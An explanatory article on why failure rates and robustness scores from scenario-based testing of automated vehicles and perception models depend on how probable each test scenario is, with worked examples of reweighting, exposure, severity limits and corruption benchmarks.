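# The probability of test scenarios and what it means for robustness claims

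## What is a scenario dataset, and what does it leave out?

Scenario-based testing checks whether a safety-critical system, most often an automated vehicle, behaves safely. Engineers describe situations the system could meet, put it through them in simulation, on a test track or on the road, and record how it does. Each description is called a scenario and covers how a situation develops over a short time, such as a car changing lanes into the gap ahead of the vehicle under test (a "cut-in"). A scenario dataset is a collection of scenarios. Developers usually condense the test results into a number, such as a failure rate or a robustness score (how well performance holds up when conditions change). That number describes real driving only if someone knows how likely each scenario is, and a scenario dataset can be usable for testing without containing that information.

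*Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024), by de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, treats a drive as a continuous sequence of scenarios that may overlap. Analysts decide where each one begins and ends. A scenario does not include pass/fail criteria, and *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) follows the standard ISO/PAS 21448 in using "test case" only for a scenario to which someone has added them. Tests also usually leave out some detail of the original events. When the consumer testing body Euro NCAP checks emergency braking, it usually stages one vehicle and one collision partner, though the real event behind the test may have involved several road users.

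### Why engineers stopped relying on test miles

Developers traditionally showed that driver assistance systems were safe by driving a great many kilometres. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, call this economically unacceptable for higher levels of automation. One reason is that a highly automated vehicle, unlike a driver assistance system, cannot rely on a person to step in when it cannot cope. It has to handle even rare situations by itself, and a test fleet must drive enormous distances to encounter them. De Gelder and colleagues add that testing by prototype drives alone would be unsafe as well as infeasible. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers, reach the same conclusion about mileage and extend it to disengagement reports, which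 count how often a human had to take over from the system.

Scenario-based testing has only partly replaced testing by miles driven. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's proposed approval scheme still includes road tests and monitoring after deployment, alongside simulation and track tests.

Counting miles also had the advantage that nobody needed to know how probable each scenario was. A car driven in ordinary traffic, in the place where it will be used, meets each scenario about as often as it will once deployed. An engineer who picks scenarios from a list has to get their probabilities from somewhere else.

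### One cut-in at three levels of detail

Menzel and colleagues distinguish functional, logical and concrete scenarios. Their example is a car following a truck through a motorway bend, but the same steps work for a cut-in.

A functional scenario describes a driving situation in words, such as "on a two-lane motorway, a car from the neighbouring lane moves in ahead of the vehicle under test." Experts use these descriptions early in development to discuss what could go wrong, and they need an agreed vocabulary so that "moves in ahead" means the same thing to all of them.

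To get a logical scenario, engineers replace the words with parameters and give each one a range. For example, the gap between the two cars might range from 5 to 60 metres, and the other car might travel anywhere from 10 metres per second slower than the vehicle under test to 5 metres per second faster. A serious version would have many more parameters, such as lane width, the duration of the lane change and road friction. Engineers can also state how the parameters depend on each other. Menzel and colleagues mention that lane width correlates with curve radius.

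They also write that the ranges "can optionally be specified with probability distributions". Their own example includes a distribution for every parameter, and they consider this helpful for generating tests, but ranges without distributions also satisfy their definition. From the ranges alone, an engineer can tell that a gap of 5 metres is possible, but not whether it happens in one cut-in out of ten or one out of ten thousand.

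A concrete scenario fixes every parameter. For example, the gap might be 12 metres and the other car 6 metres per second slower. The cars would collide after two seconds if neither changed speed, so the test shows whether the system brakes in time. Only concrete scenarios can be run as tests, but a logical scenario with continuous ranges yields infinitely many of them, so someone has to choose which to run. Menzel and colleagues point to standard software-testing techniques, which pick one value from each group that should produce the same behaviour, pick values at the edges of the ranges, and combine them systematically. These techniques don't require probabilities, and Menzel and colleagues concede that the approach lacks a way to determine meaningful test coverage.

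Engineers can also choose a scenario's values by imagining a particular driver. In its worked example, *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) sets a large following distance because the driver has a high need for safety. A laboratory can run that test without knowing how common such drivers are. The paper also describes the reverse process, in which analysts find concrete scenarios in a recorded drive and assign each to a logical scenario. This process can provide frequencies because analysts can count the recorded events.

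### The domain a system is built for and the domain it meets

Which scenarios belong in the set depends on where the vehicle will drive. The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) distinguishes two domains. The operational design domain (ODD) contains the conditions under which the developers designed the system to operate safely. The target operational domain (TOD) contains the real-world conditions that the system may meet where it is deployed. Two manufacturers' cars in the same city can therefore share a TOD but have different ODDs.

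ISO is not entirely consistent about how the TOD and the ODD relate. It first describes the TOD as often the larger of the two, then expects the ODD of any system operating in a TOD to include the whole TOD, and finally allows either one to contain the other. The second statement makes most sense as a requirement on developers, a reading that ISO itself offers. ISO also accepts that in practice no ODD will cover everything in a TOD, so it wants vehicles to have fallback manoeuvres for when they leave their ODD.

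De Gelder and colleagues allow for a partial overlap between the ODD and the TOD, which is probably the usual case. For example, developers might design a shuttle for dry roads, rain and tunnels, but the city that buys it has no tunnels and does have winter fog, which the developers left out. The tunnels are only in the ODD, so the effort spent on them was wasted. The fog is only in the TOD, so nobody can guarantee that the shuttle is safe in it. De Gelder and colleagues also add a region for the part of the TOD that no one has described yet.

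*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) compares test sets only with the part of the TOD that lies inside the ODD. This is reasonable if the vehicle reliably refuses to drive outside its ODD. However, under this comparison the shuttle's test set could match its target perfectly and contain no fog.

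Both domains are sets of conditions, and they don't include how often each condition occurs. Fog, for example, is either in the TOD or outside it, whether it occurs on two mornings a year or sixty.

### Four ways to build a scenario set

Experts can write a scenario catalogue from what they know or derive one from a regulation. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that specified logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system based on a UN regulation. Euro NCAP has traditionally drawn heavily on accident research, and it also considers a test's feasibility and cost. Such catalogues usually have no probabilities, and a scenario's share of the tests doesn't indicate its share of driving. However, in the hazard analysis required by the functional safety standard ISO 26262, experts rate how often a vehicle will be in a given operational scenario,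 so a catalogue may come with a rough judgement of frequency.

Recordings of ordinary traffic, known as naturalistic driving data, are the main source of actual numbers. TNO's StreetWise database is built from such recordings. Its software uses the tracked positions and speeds of surrounding road users to detect activities such as braking or changing lanes, combines these activities into scenarios, and computes parameters for each scenario. Analysts can then count how many cut-ins occur per hour and fit a probability distribution to their gaps and relative speeds.

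Probabilities estimated from a scenario dataset describe the traffic on the recorded roads, during the recorded months, as far as the sensors could detect it. A sensor with a narrow forward view misses crossing road users that a wider view would include. De Gelder and colleagues warn that simply pooling recordings from different places or sensors gives inaccurate distributions, because the sources do not share one underlying distribution. Examples of rare scenarios also remain few, since a vehicle may drive millions of kilometres before it first meets a particular one.

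Other collections keep only critical events, such as accident databases and the output of event data recorders that store data only when, say, deceleration passes a threshold. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate version at the robotaxi company Waymo, where a "critic" model flags poor driving in over 100 million autonomous miles and the flagged cases go back into a simulator. Although the events in such a collection come from real roads, their frequencies describe only the events that passed the filter. Suppose a fleet meets 20,000 cut-ins, of which one in 1,000 triggers the recorder, and 60,000 cases of a leading car braking, of which one in 6,000 does. The collection then holds 20 cut-ins and 10 braking events, so cut-ins make up two thirds of the data but only a quarter of what the fleet met. To correct for this, an analyst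 needs to know how often each kind of scenario passes the filter, which takes data on the uneventful cases that the recorder discarded.

Computers generate the remaining datasets. Simulators such as CARLA let engineers stage situations that would be too dangerous or expensive on a road. Abbaspour and colleagues cite Adver-City, a dataset that uses CARLA to recreate dangerous road configurations from accident reports, with glare and heavy fog added. They also describe generative world models, which are learned simulators that produce possible futures. In adversarial generation, an algorithm searches for scenarios that the system under test handles badly. All of these procedures produce some scenarios more often than others, so in a sense each has a distribution, but that distribution comes from the procedure rather than from real traffic. If an algorithm draws gaps evenly between 5 and 60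 metres, a gap below 10 metres has a probability of 9 per cent in the test set, regardless of how often such gaps occur on the road. An adversarial search concentrates on scenarios where the system is weak, so its output also changes with the system.

Generated scenarios can still reflect how often situations occur in real traffic. TNO samples test scenarios from distributions it has estimated from recorded traffic, which carries over the estimated probabilities and their errors.

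### Failure probability, exposure and representativeness

The operational distribution gives the probability with which each scenario occurs in real use. Failure probability is an average over it: draw a scenario at random from real operation, run the system in it, note whether it fails, and repeat indefinitely. The share of failures is the failure probability. As a formula,

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int F(s)\,p_{\text{op}}(s)\,ds$$

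where $s$ is a concrete scenario, $F(s)$ is the chance that the system fails in it, and $p_{\text{op}}(s)$ is the probability density of that scenario in operation. If there are only finitely many scenarios, the integral becomes a sum. De Gelder and colleagues use the same expression for one category of scenarios at a time, with a collision as the failure.

Invented numbers for the cut-in make this concrete. Let 90 per cent of cut-ins leave more than 30 metres, and let the system never fail in those. Another 9.9 per cent leave 10 to 30 metres, and it fails in one of 10,000. The last 0.1 per cent leave less than 10 metres, and it fails in one of ten. Then

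$$P_{\text{fail}} = 0.9 \times 0 + 0.099 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.1 \approx 0.00011$$

or about 11 failures in 100,000 cut-ins. Nine tenths of that figure comes from one cut-in in a thousand. Tests can supply the failure chances in this sum. They cannot supply the 90, 9.9 and 0.1 per cent, which are facts about traffic.

A passenger would probably rather know the number of failures per hour. Calculating it requires exposure, which is how often the vehicle meets a scenario per hour, per mile or per trip. De Gelder and colleagues define exposure as the expected number of occurrences per hour of driving. With two cut-ins per hour, the system above fails about once in 4,500 hours. To calculate risk, the researchers also include the probability that a collision injures or kills someone.

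Exposure depends on how broadly analysts define a scenario. If they drop the 60-metre limit and count cut-ins at any distance, exposure rises and the failure probability per cut-in falls, but failures per hour stay the same if the added cut-ins are harmless. This is a good reason to distrust a failure probability "per scenario" reported without an exposure. Scenario categories can also overlap. A car that overtakes in a tunnel and then moves in ahead belongs to several of TNO's categories, so adding up the risks of all categories counts some events more than once and gives an upper bound on the total risk.

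The remaining term is representativeness, or how well a dataset matches the world. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) gives guidance on AI in safety-related vehicle functions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues quote its definition, under which data are representative if their distribution "corresponds to the information in the environment" of the phenomenon they are meant to capture, and if they are "free of biases". The definition doesn't specify which environment, and the literature that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues survey sometimes uses the ODD and sometimes the TOD. They also note that researchers can count the scenarios in a test set but can only estimate the distribution in the TOD from limited data.

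According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the European aviation regulator EASA anticipates in its guidance a test of whether the data follow the distribution prescribed for the input space. This is easier to check than whether the data match the real world, because an applicant has the prescribed distribution in writing. But a dataset can pass the test even if the prescribed distribution is inaccurate.

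ISO/PAS 8800 lists completeness and representativeness as separate properties. Abbaspour and colleagues explain completeness as coverage of the defined input space and its safety-critical scenarios, so a dataset without night scenes is incomplete for a car that will drive at night. A complete dataset can still be badly unrepresentative, because a list of possible scenarios leaves out how often each occurs. That information requires a probability distribution. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues work through an example with five two-way factors: clear or adverse weather, highway or urban road, day or night, light or heavy traffic, and speeds up to or above 50. These factors make 32 combinations. In a test set with one scenario for each, fast driving in heavy city traffic on a stormy night would make up about 3 per cent of the scenarios, the same share as fast driving in light highway traffic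 on a clear day.

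## Why does a failure rate depend on how likely the scenarios are?

A failure rate is an average over scenarios, so weighting the scenarios differently can change which of two systems has the lower rate, even with the same test results.

In an invented example, a city has to choose between two automated driving systems, A and B. Every scenario on its roads belongs to one of three classes, and a laboratory measures each system's failure chances without error.

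| Class | Share of scenarios in operation | A fails in | B fails in | A's failures per 100,000 scenarios | B's failures per 100,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 99 |
| Cut-ins | 0.9% | 1% | 0.5% | 9 | 4.5 |
| Pedestrians at night | 0.1% | 20% | 5% | 20 | 5 |
| All | 100% | | | 38.9 | 108.5 |

If the laboratory runs the same number of tests in each class and pools the results, A fails in 7.0 per cent of them and B in 1.9 per cent, so B looks almost four times better. On the city's roads, B fails nearly three times as often as A, in 0.109 per cent of scenarios compared with 0.039 per cent. The ranking reverses because night pedestrians make up a third of the laboratory's tests but only a thousandth of the scenarios the vehicles meet on the road.

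B could be the better choice in another city. If night pedestrians made up 0.56 per cent of scenarios there instead of 0.1 per cent, and ordinary driving made up correspondingly less, A and B would fail equally often. If the share of night pedestrians were any higher, B would fail less often.

Developers who try to improve the pooled score can also work on the wrong failures. Suppose B's developers eliminate every failure with night pedestrians. B's laboratory score falls from 1.9 to 0.2 per cent, but its failure rate on the road falls only from 0.109 to 0.104 per cent. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with an old finding from conventional software. E. Adams studied large IBM systems and found that over 60 per cent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which causes a failure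 about once in 5,000 years of operation. Developers could fix a great many of these without making the software noticeably more reliable.

### Why more tests do not help

The laboratory might hope to get closer to the truth by running more tests. Suppose it picks the class of each test at random, with equal chances. If it then uses the pooled failure rate $\hat{P}$ as an estimate of the operational failure probability $P_{\text{op}}$, its expected squared error after $n$ tests is

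$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{P} - P_{\text{op}})^2\big] = (P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{op}})^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $P_{\text{test}}$ is the failure probability under the test distribution and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single test result. The first term is the squared bias, and it doesn't contain $n$. Only the second term shrinks as the laboratory adds tests. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, state this result for road tests, where two software versions may have driven in different traffic.

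For system A, the bias is 6.96 percentage points. A typical 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6.1 to 7.9 per cent after 3,000 tests, and from about 6.9 to 7.1 per cent after 300,000. The true operational failure rate, 0.039 per cent, is far outside both. Both intervals correctly describe how often A fails in the laboratory's mix of tests, but a reader who takes them as estimates of its failure rate on the road will be just as mistaken after 300,000 tests as after 3,000, and more confident.

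Survey researchers call this the Big Data Paradox. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India in 2021 with figures from the vaccination portal CoWIN. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 respondents, but they were not a probability sample of the population, and its errors averaged 37 per cent. The smaller one had a median of 2,700 respondents and a more careful design, and its errors averaged 14 per cent.

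*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which discusses evidence about deployed AI systems, makes the general point that more data improve an evaluation only if they reduce uncertainty about how the observations relate to the claim. In the example, counting how often the city's vehicles meet pedestrians at night would reduce that uncertainty, but running another 100,000 laboratory tests would not.

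### How to reweight test results

If the laboratory knows the operational shares, it can correct its results without running a single new test. Let $p_i$ be the share of class $i$ in operation, $t_i$ its share of the tests, and $F_i$ the chance that the system fails in it. The operational failure probability is the sum of $p_i F_i$ over all classes. Multiplying and dividing each term by $t_i$ gives

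$$\sum_i p_i F_i = \sum_i t_i \left(\frac{p_i}{t_i}\right) F_i$$

The right-hand side is an average over the test distribution, with each result multiplied by its importance weight, $p_i/t_i$. This weighted average equals the operational average. For continuous parameters, such as the gap in a cut-in, probability densities replace the shares $p_i$ and $t_i$.

Each class makes up a third of the laboratory's tests, so the weights are 2.97 for ordinary driving, 0.027 for cut-ins and 0.003 for night pedestrians. For system A this gives

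$$\frac{2.97 \times 0.01\% + 0.027 \times 1\% + 0.003 \times 20\%}{3} \approx 0.039\%$$

which is the figure for the road. One failure in ordinary driving now counts as much as 990 failures with night pedestrians.

The same ratio appears throughout recent work on automated driving. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides an assumed distribution of exposure over the ODD by the distribution the tests come from. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, compute it for a whole simulated drive by multiplying one ratio for each step of the surrounding traffic's behaviour. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) expresses the correction in counts, using exposure to convert the number of failures in scenario tests into the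 number expected in natural traffic.

Lu and colleagues state two conditions for the identity. The first, overlap, requires every type of scenario that occurs in operation to occur in the tests too. If the laboratory had run no tests with night pedestrians, it would have no results to weight for that scenario. It would report a failure rate of 0.019 per cent for system A, missing half of the failures, and could not detect the gap from its data.

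The second condition is that the system must fail equally often within a class in the laboratory and in the real world. This is harder to satisfy, because a class usually contains easy and difficult cases. Suppose all the laboratory's night pedestrians wear dark clothes and step out from behind a parked van, while nine out of ten real ones use a lit crossing, where A fails only 2 per cent of the time. A's true failure chance in this class is then 3.8 per cent instead of 20, and its overall rate is 0.023 per cent instead of 0.039. The weights can't correct this, because they adjust only how much each class counts, and the error is in the mix of cases within the class. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, therefore let testers choose how many tests to run in each class but require the selection within a class to represent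 the real world.

The Indian survey may have had a similar problem. Its estimates were already weighted but were still far off. Weighting by age and region, for instance, would not correct the error if vaccinated people were more likely to respond at every age and in every region.

A simulator can violate the second condition even when the mix of scenarios is perfect, because a system may behave differently in simulation than on a real road. In a made-up example from Zhao and colleagues, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The engineers want 95 per cent confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points. Doubling the number of simulated tests does not reach that confidence, but improving the simulator does.

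### What 1,000 tests per class can establish

Even if both conditions hold and the shares are exact, the corrected estimate can be too noisy to use. With $n_i$ tests in class $i$, its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{p_i^2\,F_i(1-F_i)}{n_i}}$$

For system A and 1,000 tests per class, this comes to about 0.031 percentage points, nearly as large as the 0.039 per cent that the laboratory wants to measure. Ordinary driving accounts for 99 per cent of the variance. The system fails in only one of 10,000 ordinary scenarios, so nine times out of ten the laboratory sees no failures in its 1,000 ordinary tests and estimates an overall rate of around 0.03 per cent. In most of the remaining cases it sees one failure and estimates about 0.13 per cent, which is higher than B's true rate.

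More tests now help, provided they are ordinary ones. With 10,000 ordinary tests, the standard error falls to about 0.010 percentage points, while ten times as many pedestrian tests would barely change it. This is a problem for anyone who values scenario-based testing for skipping uneventful driving. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) notes that testers often select challenging scenarios, and recommends testing common ones too, to understand performance across the ODD. Importance sampling tests dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then applies these weights. It can reduce the number of ordinary tests needed, but only if engineers can guess which ordinary scenarios are likely to go wrong.

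Weighting can also make an estimate less accurate. It removes the bias but usually adds variance, and Lu and colleagues show that it reduces the expected squared error only when the squared bias exceeds the added variance divided by $n$. A laboratory with few tests and a test distribution already close to the operational one may do better without weighting. In the example, the bias is 6.96 percentage points, so weighting is clearly better. However, the theorem assumes a large number of tests and exact weights, and real weights come from traffic estimates that contain errors.

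### When a ranking needs no weights

A buyer can sometimes tell which system is better without knowing the operational shares. If one system fails no more often than the other in every class, its average failure rate is no higher under any set of shares, because no term in its sum is larger. Statisticians call this dominance. It doesn't show how much better the system is, or whether either system is safe enough. A and B can't be ranked this way, because A is better in ordinary driving and B is better in the other two classes.

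For dominance to imply a lower overall failure rate, both systems must also meet the same scenarios equally often. Liu and colleagues note that a vehicle's own driving affects which scenarios it meets. For example, staying out of other drivers' blind spots makes cut-ins less likely. Suppose a system C fails in 0.8 per cent of cut-ins and otherwise matches A, and therefore dominates A. If C lingers in blind spots and so meets twice as many cut-ins, it fails in 0.044 per cent of all scenarios, compared with A's 0.039 per cent.

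Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, want to drop the weights much more often. They call a scenario dangerous if the time to collision falls below a threshold at any point, and they compare vehicles by the proportion of the scenario space that is dangerous for each. This needs no naturalistic driving data, and rare scenarios are as easy to sample as common ones. They acknowledge that the crash rate is the same quantity with each scenario weighted by its probability, and that the two methods can give different results, but they argue that both will rank highly automated vehicles in approximately the same order. They reason that two good vehicles differ only in a small set of borderline scenarios, most of them improbable, so the weights have little influence.

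The argument works when one vehicle nearly dominates the other, as Zhou and colleagues explain. If the better vehicle has almost no failures that the worse one avoids, the ranking is right with or without weights. Otherwise, the argument seems too optimistic. If the scenarios where only one vehicle fails are few and improbable, the two crash rates will be close, but which one is lower still depends on the relative probabilities of those scenarios. One may occur once in ten thousand drives and another once in ten million. Dividing every failure chance in the table above by 1,000 would make both A and B excellent, but the equal-weight and operational averages would still rank them in opposite orders.

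There is also some evidence that failures aren't confined to improbable scenarios. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90 per cent of automated vehicle crashes occurred without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This suggests that vehicles may well differ in how often they fail in common scenarios, where the weights are largest. It doesn't show that ordinary conditions are riskier per mile, since most driving takes place in them.

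### Rare failures with terrible consequences

Many people would refuse to let system A onto the road, because it fails with one in five of the pedestrians it meets at night. The average failure rate of 0.039 per cent doesn't show this, and it also counts a dented bumper and a death as one failure each.

This is a good objection to counting failures, and the usual answer is to count harm instead. Op den Camp and de Gelder do this by weighting each scenario's crash probability by severity as well as exposure. Suppose that a failure with a night pedestrian does 100 units of harm and any other failure does one. Per 100,000 scenarios, A then causes about 2,019 units of harm and B about 604, so the city should choose B after all. B causes less harm than A whenever a night pedestrian failure does more than 5.6 times as much harm as any other failure.

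Exposure matters just as much. If the same systems drive mostly on motorways, where they meet night pedestrians a hundred times less often, A causes about 39 units of harm per 100,000 scenarios and B about 109. A is again the better choice, even though the failure chances and harm weights haven't changed.

Some regulators may not want to trade dents against deaths on a single scale. Myers and Saigol propose separate limits for each class and each level of severity. They developed the scheme for MUSICC, a prototype British scenario database for approving automated vehicles. A regulator decides how often per hour of use any one class of scenarios may lead to an outcome of a given severity or worse. The "or worse" is there so that a vehicle cannot pass the limit on close following by colliding instead. Testers then divide this tolerable rate by the exposure to get the acceptable share of failures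 in tests:

$$\text{acceptable share of tests} = \frac{\text{tolerable events per hour}}{\text{scenarios met per hour}}$$

For example, suppose the regulator tolerates one life-threatening collision per ten million hours in each class. The system may then cause such a collision in one of every 100 million scenarios if the vehicle meets that class ten times an hour, or in one of every 10,000 if it meets the class once in 1,000 hours. A rough estimate of exposure is sometimes enough. If all of A's failures with night pedestrians were life-threatening, its 20 per cent failure rate would be acceptable only if it met such a pedestrian less than once in two million hours. A vehicle in a city clearly meets them more often than that, so no traffic survey is needed to reject the failure rate.

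One weakness of the scheme is that each class gets its own allowance. A regulator who divides driving into 200 classes permits up to 200 times the stated rate overall, and splitting one class into two doubles the failure rate allowed there. To find the total risk, someone still has to add up the risks from all the classes, accounting for the exposure to each.

Myers and Saigol also concede that a large error margin remains for common classes in which serious outcomes are rare. In their example, the limit is one serious outcome in ten million tests. A vehicle exactly at that limit has a 37 per cent chance of completing ten million simulated tests without a serious outcome, so even a perfect record does not show that the vehicle is better than the limit. For such classes, they suggest also counting less serious events, such as the vehicle cutting into its safety margins. This relies on the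 assumption, common in safety management, that minor accidents become more frequent when major ones do.

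## What do measured robustness and uncertainty mean without a scenario distribution?

Developers often report a robustness score or a confidence level instead of a failure rate for a perception system, the software that finds cars and people in camera images. These numbers either depend on how likely each scenario is, just as a failure rate does, or don't measure how often the system will fail.

### Four quantities called robustness

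When a hypothetical vehicle detector reports a vehicle, it fails by being wrong 5 per cent of the time in clear weather and 40 per cent of the time in fog. Researchers could turn these two results into four robustness figures. In the table, $F(d)$ is the chance of failure under condition $d$.

| Quantity | Formula | Value for the detector | What it tells a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over a set $D$ | $\max_{d \in D} F(d)$ | 40% | No condition in the set has a higher failure rate |
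| Average over a fixed list of $K$ conditions | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} F(d_k)$ | 22.5% | The failure rate if every condition on the list were equally common |
| Failure probability under a stated distribution $p$ | $\sum_d p(d)\,F(d)$ | 10% if one scene in seven is foggy | The failure rate wherever $p$ is the real mix |
| Worst average over a family of distributions $\mathcal{P}$ | $\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_d p(d)\,F(d)$ | 13.75% if at most a quarter of scenes are foggy | An upper limit wherever the real mix belongs to the family |

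The worst case is the only measure that doesn't require probabilities for the conditions. If engineers prove that a system never fails under any condition in the set, its failure probability is zero under every distribution over that set. A bad worst case is harder to use because it doesn't account for how often each condition occurs. The detector's 40 per cent, for example, is the same in a desert city and in a foggy port.

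In image recognition, the set usually contains every change to an image below some small size, and an algorithm searches for the change that fools the classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write this adversarial robustness as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|<b} P\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

which is the lowest accuracy that any change $\delta$ smaller than a budget $b$ can cause. The probability is taken over the images $x$, so even this worst case depends on which images are in the test set.

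Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed failure probability as an alternative to formal verification, which asks only whether any input violates a required property. They argue that a network good enough to be useful will almost certainly have some violations, and that a manufacturer then needs to know how many. Their measure takes a distribution $p(x)$ over inputs and a function $s(x)$ that is zero or higher whenever the network violates the property:

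$$\mathcal{I} = \int \mathbb{1}\{s(x) \ge 0\}\,p(x)\,dx$$

*Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) turns the same idea into a pass/fail criterion by calling a network robust if it behaves properly with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ under the input distribution.

Both definitions need a distribution, but mathematically it doesn't have to be the operational one. For images of handwritten digits, Webb and colleagues suggest a uniform distribution over small pixel changes, which is easy to sample from but doesn't describe how images from any real camera vary. They also allow $p$ to give more weight to more damaging violations, in which case the result is no longer a frequency. The advantage over a fixed list is that $p$ is explicit, so readers can object to it and substitute another.

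The worst average over a family of distributions depends on how broad the family is. If the family contains only one distribution, the worst average is the failure probability under that distribution. If the family contains every possible mix of conditions, the worst average equals the worst case, because the worst mix consists entirely of the worst condition. A narrower family therefore makes the worst average more informative, but someone has to justify leaving out the other mixes.

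### The weights hidden in a corruption benchmark

Most published robustness scores for image recognition are averages over a fixed list. Hendrycks and Dietterich set the pattern with ImageNet-C, for which they applied 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, to a standard set of photographs at five levels of severity. Their definition of corruption robustness is an average over corruptions, and they introduce a probability for each that approximates its "real-world frequency". The score they then compute has no such frequencies in it:

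$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}_c$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the classifier's error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and the denominator is the same sum for AlexNet, an older classifier used as a baseline. Errors in the mildest fog count as much as errors in the thickest. Three of the 15 corruption types are forms of noise, so noise gets a fifth of the weight. Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes a mistake count for more under a corruption that AlexNet handled well, regardless of how common that corruption is.

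These weights can change which classifier ranks higher. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, VGG-19 with batch normalisation (a training technique) has an mCE of 81.6 and ResNet-18 has 84.7, where lower is better. But ResNet-18 does better on pixelation, frosted-glass blur and elastic distortion, so it would be the better choice for a camera that suffers mainly from pixelation. ResNet-50 beats VGG-19 on all 15 corruption types, so it would stay ahead under any weighting of the types, at least if the severities within each type are weighted equally.

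*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that the quality of a robustness estimate varies a lot with the choice of corruptions, and proposes measuring how much corruptions overlap. Two corruptions overlap when networks robust to one tend to be robust to the other. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, keeps overlapping corruptions on purpose because similar scores can come from different faults that need different repairs. This is a good reason to test each overlapping corruption, but it doesn't justify counting each one in an average.

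Real frequencies to replace the equal weights would be hard to find. According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), synthetic fog in such benchmarks typically follows a fixed schedule of parameters and a simplified model of the atmosphere. Weather stations record visibility in metres, and there is no record of how often "severity 3" occurs.

Testing on real photographs removes this difficulty, but the conditions may still be weighted equally. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on clear daytime images and tested them on ACDC, a set of real driving images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. Their Weather Robustness Index is the average accuracy over the four conditions, each counted equally, divided by the accuracy in clear weather. The detector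 YOLO11m scores 0.75, which they rate "moderately weak". It would score 1.01, or "highly robust", if all the bad conditions were fog, and 0.46, well inside the lowest category, if they were all night.

Dividing by clear-weather accuracy causes a separate problem, because a model can have a higher index if it is less accurate in clear weather. Faster R-CNN has the highest index of the five, 0.80, yet YOLO11m is more accurate in clear weather and in all four adverse conditions.

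### Do the scores carry over to real weather?

Even with the right weights, a score from synthetic tests helps only if artificial fog affects systems roughly as real fog does. Recent studies support this assumption for some comparisons between models, but much less for individual kinds of weather and hardly at all for absolute performance.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence. It tests many models that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same images from cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, and compares their average accuracy under 15 synthetic corruptions with their average accuracy on ACDC. The correlation across models was 0.759. For snow alone it was 0.867, but for fog it was 0.349, and between synthetic brightness changes and real night it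 was 0.270. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than synthetic fog did.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. That seems fair for the average, though a correlation of 0.759 leaves over 40 per cent of the variance between models unexplained. Synthetic corruptions are a poor basis for claims about fog or night. ACDC is itself a test set, and its shares of fog, rain, snow and night don't represent the weather in any particular city.

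*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions about driving videos, some with artificial rain, snow, darkness or fog and some recorded in the real conditions. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat the similarly sized Cosmos-Reason2 under all four artificial conditions but lost to it under all four real ones. However, the artificial and real sets used different video collections and different methods of writing questions, so the roads or the questions may have caused part of the reversal. Fine-tuning another model on the artificial set still raised its accuracy on the real videos from 76.7 to 81.1 per cent.

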